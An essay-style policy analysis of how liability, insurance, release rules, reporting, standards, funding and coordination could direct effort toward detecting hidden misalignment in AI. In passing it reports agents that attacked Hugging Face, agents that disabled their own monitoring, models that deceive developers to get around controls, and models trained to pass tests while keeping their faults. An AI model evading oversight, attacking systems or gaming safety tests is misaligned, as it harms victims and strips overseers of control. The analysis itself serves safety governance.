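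So hidden misalignment may attract little effort even if it is the most dangerous kind. Cheap research by AI agents could widen the gap between progress on visible failures and progress on hidden ones. If agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study can correct any failure that has a benchmark, developers will make rapid progress on everything they measure, and more and more of the remaining problems will be ones they don't measure.

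Researchers can study part of the problem by building a model with a hidden fault and asking other people to find it. They know what the fault is, so they can score the attempt. Hubinger recommends more of this work, along with tools that inspect a model's internal activity. A more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test, but it won't necessarily get better at doing so without thinking about the test. The main weakness of this method is that natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

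Visible incidents can still draw effort toward hidden problems. Over the past year, Lindsey's team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of the reasons Lindsey gives are that AI systems have attacked real people and computers, and that models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. The team now works on detecting misalignment that a model never puts into words, which is close to what critics of the market argument said companies would neglect. But the team presumably has less time for its original goal, and that work might have uncovered faults that no incident has yet pointed to.

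## What would direct more effort to safety

Governments, courts, insurers and funders can try to redirect research without waiting for damaging attacks like the ones that changed the priorities of Lindsey's team. They could do this by changing how much a fault costs its builder, how easy it is to see, how clearly it is defined, or who pays for the research.

### The developer's share of the harm

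Suppose a piece of safety work costs a developer $100 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. On average it prevents $500 million of harm, five times its cost. But if the developer would bear only 10% of the harm, the work saves it just $50 million, so it declines. It has a financial reason to go ahead only if

s × Δp × H > c

where s is the share of the harm it bears, Δp the reduction in the chance of the accident, H the size of the harm and c the cost of the work. In this case it breaks even when s is 20%. Liability law raises s, and so makes the fault limit something the developer wants. Courts don't have to make developers pay for all the harm they cause, since here a rise from 10% to a little over 20% would be enough.

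The developer also has to believe that safety work reduces the risk enough to justify its cost. If its managers wrongly think the work lowers the chance of an accident by only a tenth of a percentage point, they will decline to fund it even if they expect to pay for all the damage. Boeing's managers seem to have made this kind of mistake about the 737 MAX.

A company can't pay out more than it has, though. One worth $5 billion that causes $50 billion of harm goes bankrupt after paying a tenth of it, so even a law that held it liable for all the harm would leave s at 10%. Larger companies have the same problem with larger harms. Suppose $100 million of work would lower the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point. The work would again prevent $500 million of harm on average, but a company worth $100 billion would save only $10 million. It would have to be worth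 $1 trillion to break even. If the catastrophe killed most people, the company would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue.

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy. When a small accident shows that a developer was risking a much larger one, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If some kind of carelessness causes 100 small accidents for every $50 billion catastrophe, an extra $500 million for each small accident would cover the expected cost of the catastrophe while the company could still pay. The proposal's weakness is that nobody knows the true ratio. If there were 10,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, the right sum would be $5 million.

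### The suits against OpenAI

California has sued OpenAI over an accident that did little damage, the breach of Hugging Face. The complaint, filed on 16 November 2026, seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every customer a company misled, in which case each defendant would owe $2.5 billion if a million customers were misled.

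The state also wants any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations and a court order to stop the practices behind them. The order could matter more than the money. The state seeks it under public nuisance law, which lets a state act against a danger to the community, so a court could impose it before a worse accident happens and regardless of what OpenAI could afford to pay.

OpenAI's spokesperson said California's suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit, filed in June, includes claims of negligence and of strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).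 These cases will probably lead to more work on how chatbots treat vulnerable people than on hidden misalignment.

The Federal Trade Commission has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in October. Like California's suit, the investigation draws on laws against deceptive business practices. A company can lower its risk of a deception claim by making its products safer, but it can also do so by promising less.

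### Insurance

Insurance turns the risk of a rare loss into a yearly bill. If adopting a better test would cut a developer's premium from $60 million to $40 million a year, the developer would save $20 million a year on insurance even if it never had an accident. Fire insurers used this kind of pressure to improve electrical wiring.

AI insurance is much less developed. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A few specialists were starting to cover such claims. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, tests AI agents against its own standard before insuring them, much as Underwriters Laboratories tested switches. But these policies cover losses in the tens of millions of dollars, such as those from an agent that gives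 customers false information.

The insurers' caution is understandable, because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If their faults are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and can set its prices to cover that. If all the claims come from one flaw in a shared model, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one.

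The American nuclear industry found a way to insure part of such a risk. Each reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a pool of roughly $16 billion. An operator can therefore lose money when another operator's reactor fails. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged confidence in the whole industry, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers could form a similar pool to pay for more of the harm from an accident, but victims or taxpayers would still bear any harm beyond the pool's limit.

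### Permission to release a model

A rule about which models a developer may release applies before anyone gets hurt, so it can work even when the possible harm is too large for the developer to pay for. If a model can't go on sale until it passes a safety test, poor alignment directly limits what the developer can sell.

In the United States, such tests were still voluntary in late 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release, according to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The White House drew up a framework for vetting models but decided not to publish it, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how hard the tests are to pass.

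A compulsory test may do little to constrain developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could have released the model without the evaluation. The requirement's effect would therefore have depended on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. OpenAI released or updated four models between 7 October and 5 November. If five developers did the same, and one team needed two weeks per model, CAISI would need nine or ten teams to keep up.

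David Sacks, a former Trump official, objects that an approval agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports that he told Amodei models would wait in long queues while China adopted no such constraints. Long queues are a real danger if the agency is small, but that supports hiring more testers as much as it supports cutting the number of tests.

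On 29 September the heads of several companies signed an accord with President Trump instead. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a similar arrangement among electric utilities, which lasted almost four decades, did not get FirstEnergy to trim its trees.

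### Reports and inspectors

Liability and release rules depend on somebody noticing the fault. Reporting rules and outside inspectors act on that step.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion in Europe, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. New York has also passed disclosure rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further, with regular reports on a developer's overall risk and at least one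 qualified independent evaluator.

Near misses are harder to cover. California defines critical incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophe, but it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An agent that wandered into another company's server and did nothing there might not count. Aviation investigators learned a great deal from flights that landed safely, and AI researchers could probably learn as much from agents that nearly did harm.

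Lawsuits can discourage voluntary reports. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, about a third of those it acknowledged. But the complaint also cites problems that OpenAI had published, including agents that disabled their own monitoring. A rival that published nothing would have given the state less to cite. Mandatory reporting would reduce the advantage of staying silent, especially if penalties were low for prompt reports and high for concealment.

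Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Such access could help reveal hidden misalignment, since an evaluator might see a suspicious result that the company doesn't publish.

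Amodei takes bank supervision as his model, in which some regulators work inside the bank. American regulators already had examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, so access doesn't guarantee that inspectors will understand what they see or that anyone will act on it.

### Something definite to aim at

A standard can turn a vague worry into a critical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that nobody can enforce a legal rule until its terms have exact meanings.

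A target for detecting hidden misalignment could use models in which researchers have planted a fault. A regulator might ask for a test that finds 90% of the planted faults and raises a false alarm on no more than 5% of sound models. If only 2% of real models had such a fault, the test would flag 67 models out of 1,000, and 49 of them would be sound. A regulator who blocked every flagged model would be wrong nearly three times out of four. If the false alarm rate were 0.5%, the regulator would be right almost four times out of five. Setting the target at that lower rate would give researchers a clear reason to work on reducing false alarms.

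Developers may also learn to pass the test without removing the fault, as Anthropic found when it trained models on cases like its blackmail scenario. An evaluator would have to keep some planted faults secret and replace them often. Even then, a regulator should treat a pass as evidence rather than proof.

### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

A funder can pay for the work directly, without waiting for a court or legislature. In the first example, the developer gains $50 million from work that costs $100 million, so a grant of just over $50 million would persuade it to go ahead, and society would avoid $500 million of harm. The grant needed doesn't depend on the size of the harm, which makes this method attractive for catastrophes whose damages no company could pay. The funder does risk paying for work the company would have done anyway.

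The sums available are small beside what developers spend:

| Fund | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, pledged in 2025 | $25 billion | Health and "AI resilience", with no fixed division between them |
| ARIA, Britain | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees of safety |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call for proposals | $40 million | Technical safety research |
| Alignment Project, led by AISI, by early 2026 | £27 million | Alignment research, partly with companies' money |
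| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | The science of AI safety |

Excluding the OpenAI Foundation's pledge, these add up to about $165 million over several years, enough to pay for one project like the one in the example and part of another. The OpenAI Foundation's money could change this completely, depending on how much goes to safety and whether researchers can use it to investigate OpenAI's own models.

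Prizes and purchase commitments pay only for success. If a government promised $100 million for a test that met its target for detecting planted faults, a team that thought it had a 20% chance of winning could justify spending up to $20 million. A purchase commitment also promises that somebody will use the result. In 2009 governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers supplied them. But those vaccines were already well advanced, and researchers knew how to tell whether they worked. Grants are a better fit for basic research on hidden misalignment, because nobody can yet define success very well.

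### Agreeing to slow down

Developers may want to do more safety work but fear that a rival will take their customers during the delay. Suppose two more months of testing would save each developer $500 million by preventing accidents. Delayed sales would cost it $200 million if all its rivals waited too, but $2 billion if it waited alone. Every developer would then prefer that all of them wait, but none would wait alone. Andrew Freedman told Axios in August that how long OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety efforts lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

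In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. Signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. On 12 September, Amodei published a plan for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours.

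Six days later, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to compete less, which would make the subscriptions worth less, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs objected to a private agreement, not to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

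Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The argument for a waiver is that companies that fear a lawsuit may avoid even useful cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that safety work need not wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

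Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding by a society of professional engineers. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Several experts preferred a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan.

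Such a letter would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods or incident reports, as airlines share safety data. It would be less suitable for an agreement on how fast to improve their models, because that agreement is meant to slow competition. A law that set the same safety requirements for every developer would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't need an agreement. It would also answer the complaint in Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry shouldn't police itself, least of all under a plan from the current leading company.

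No American law can slow developers in China. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead before Chinese projects overtake them. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, which is useful but far from a shared limit. Sacks challenged the companies to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise people would know the proposal was a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season trick. If the lead is real, the companies could slow down somewhat without being overtaken.

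### How safety measures could backfire

Rules may do more to increase paperwork than to improve safety. OpenAI (2026) published a framework on 28 May explaining how its practices matched California's law and Europe's code of practice, including on loss of control. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages in the lead-up to attacking Hugging Face, and the framework didn't stop them. But written commitments have some value afterwards, because California can now compare OpenAI's public safety promises with what the company did. Such documents are most useful when an inspector can check whether a company followed them and a regulator can punish it if it didn't.

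Safety rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generic drugs can't afford it. If compliance costs every company $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 10% at one earning $200 million. California's law deals with this by applying most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company could then build a dangerous model with less supervision, so whether the strictest tests apply should probably depend on what a model can do.

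A more troubling objection is that cautious developers adopt new safety tests and reckless ones don't. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research may therefore raise the total risk by slowing down the cautious developers. Suppose a cautious and a reckless developer each do half of all AI work, and that the risk would be 1% if the cautious one did all of it and 4% if the reckless one did. The combined risk is then 2.5%. If new tests halve the cautious developer's risk but slow it so much that its share of the work falls to 30%, the combined risk rises to about 3%. If both developers had to use the tests, and the tests halved both risks, the combined risk would fall to 1.25%.

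So the objection is a good argument for making safety requirements apply to everyone. It is a weaker argument against research, because a regulator can't require a test that nobody has invented. In the example, the tests reduce risk even without a rule, as long as the cautious developer keeps at least 43% of the work.

Safety techniques can also speed up deployment. If an agent causes harm in one task out of 1,000 and does a million tasks, it causes harm 1,000 times. If it becomes ten times safer, customers may trust it with 20 million tasks, and it would then cause harm 2,000 times. The customers are presumably better off, but people outside the transaction may not be. Some researchers have worried enough about this to avoid the field or keep their results private.

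*I Would Have Solved Alignment* replies that this kind of individual withdrawal is highly counterproductive, because only people who worry about AI risk would hold back. This seems right for most alignment research, although the effect on deployment depends on the work. A method that makes agents reliable enough to run unattended will probably speed up their release. One that finds hidden faults is at least as likely to delay a release as to speed it up, and developers also learn what to fix. A funder who worries about speed should therefore prefer research on detecting faults, which companies also have less commercial reason to fund.

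### What has worked before

| Lever | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping unsafe operation | New York's street lighting, 1889 | The 737 MAX, which kept flying after its first crash |
| Binding rules with fines | American grids from 2007, probably | Depends on regulators finding violations |
| Liability | Boeing's losses after the MAX crashes, too late | International flights, where a treaty limited damages |
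| Insurance | Electrical fires | Losses too large or too new to price |
| Investigation and reporting | Airline accidents | Texas power plants after the 2011 freeze |
| Standards and targets | Electrical codes | The Tanager, which won its competition but not customers |
| Direct funding | Blind flying | Safer low-speed aircraft |
| Voluntary agreement | Airlines' sharing of safety data | Grid reliability before 2007 |

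The power to stop unsafe operation has the best record of getting a reluctant company to act quickly, because the company starts losing money at once. It works only if an official knows about the danger and is willing to use the power, and the FAA was not willing after the first 737 MAX crash. Reporting and investigation have worked well when someone could act on the findings. These histories support liability less than its prominence in debates about AI would suggest, since flying became much safer while the law still limited what airlines owed for deaths on international flights.

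The Guggenheims' direct funding worked well when airlines wanted the result and poorly when they didn't. A grant could pay for a method of detecting hidden misalignment in AI, but developers might not use it if it mostly gave them reasons to delay. So even a successful funder will need a regulator, an insurer or a large customer to require the method. A regulator can't require one until somebody has paid to develop it, so public money for detection should come before a rule that depends on it.
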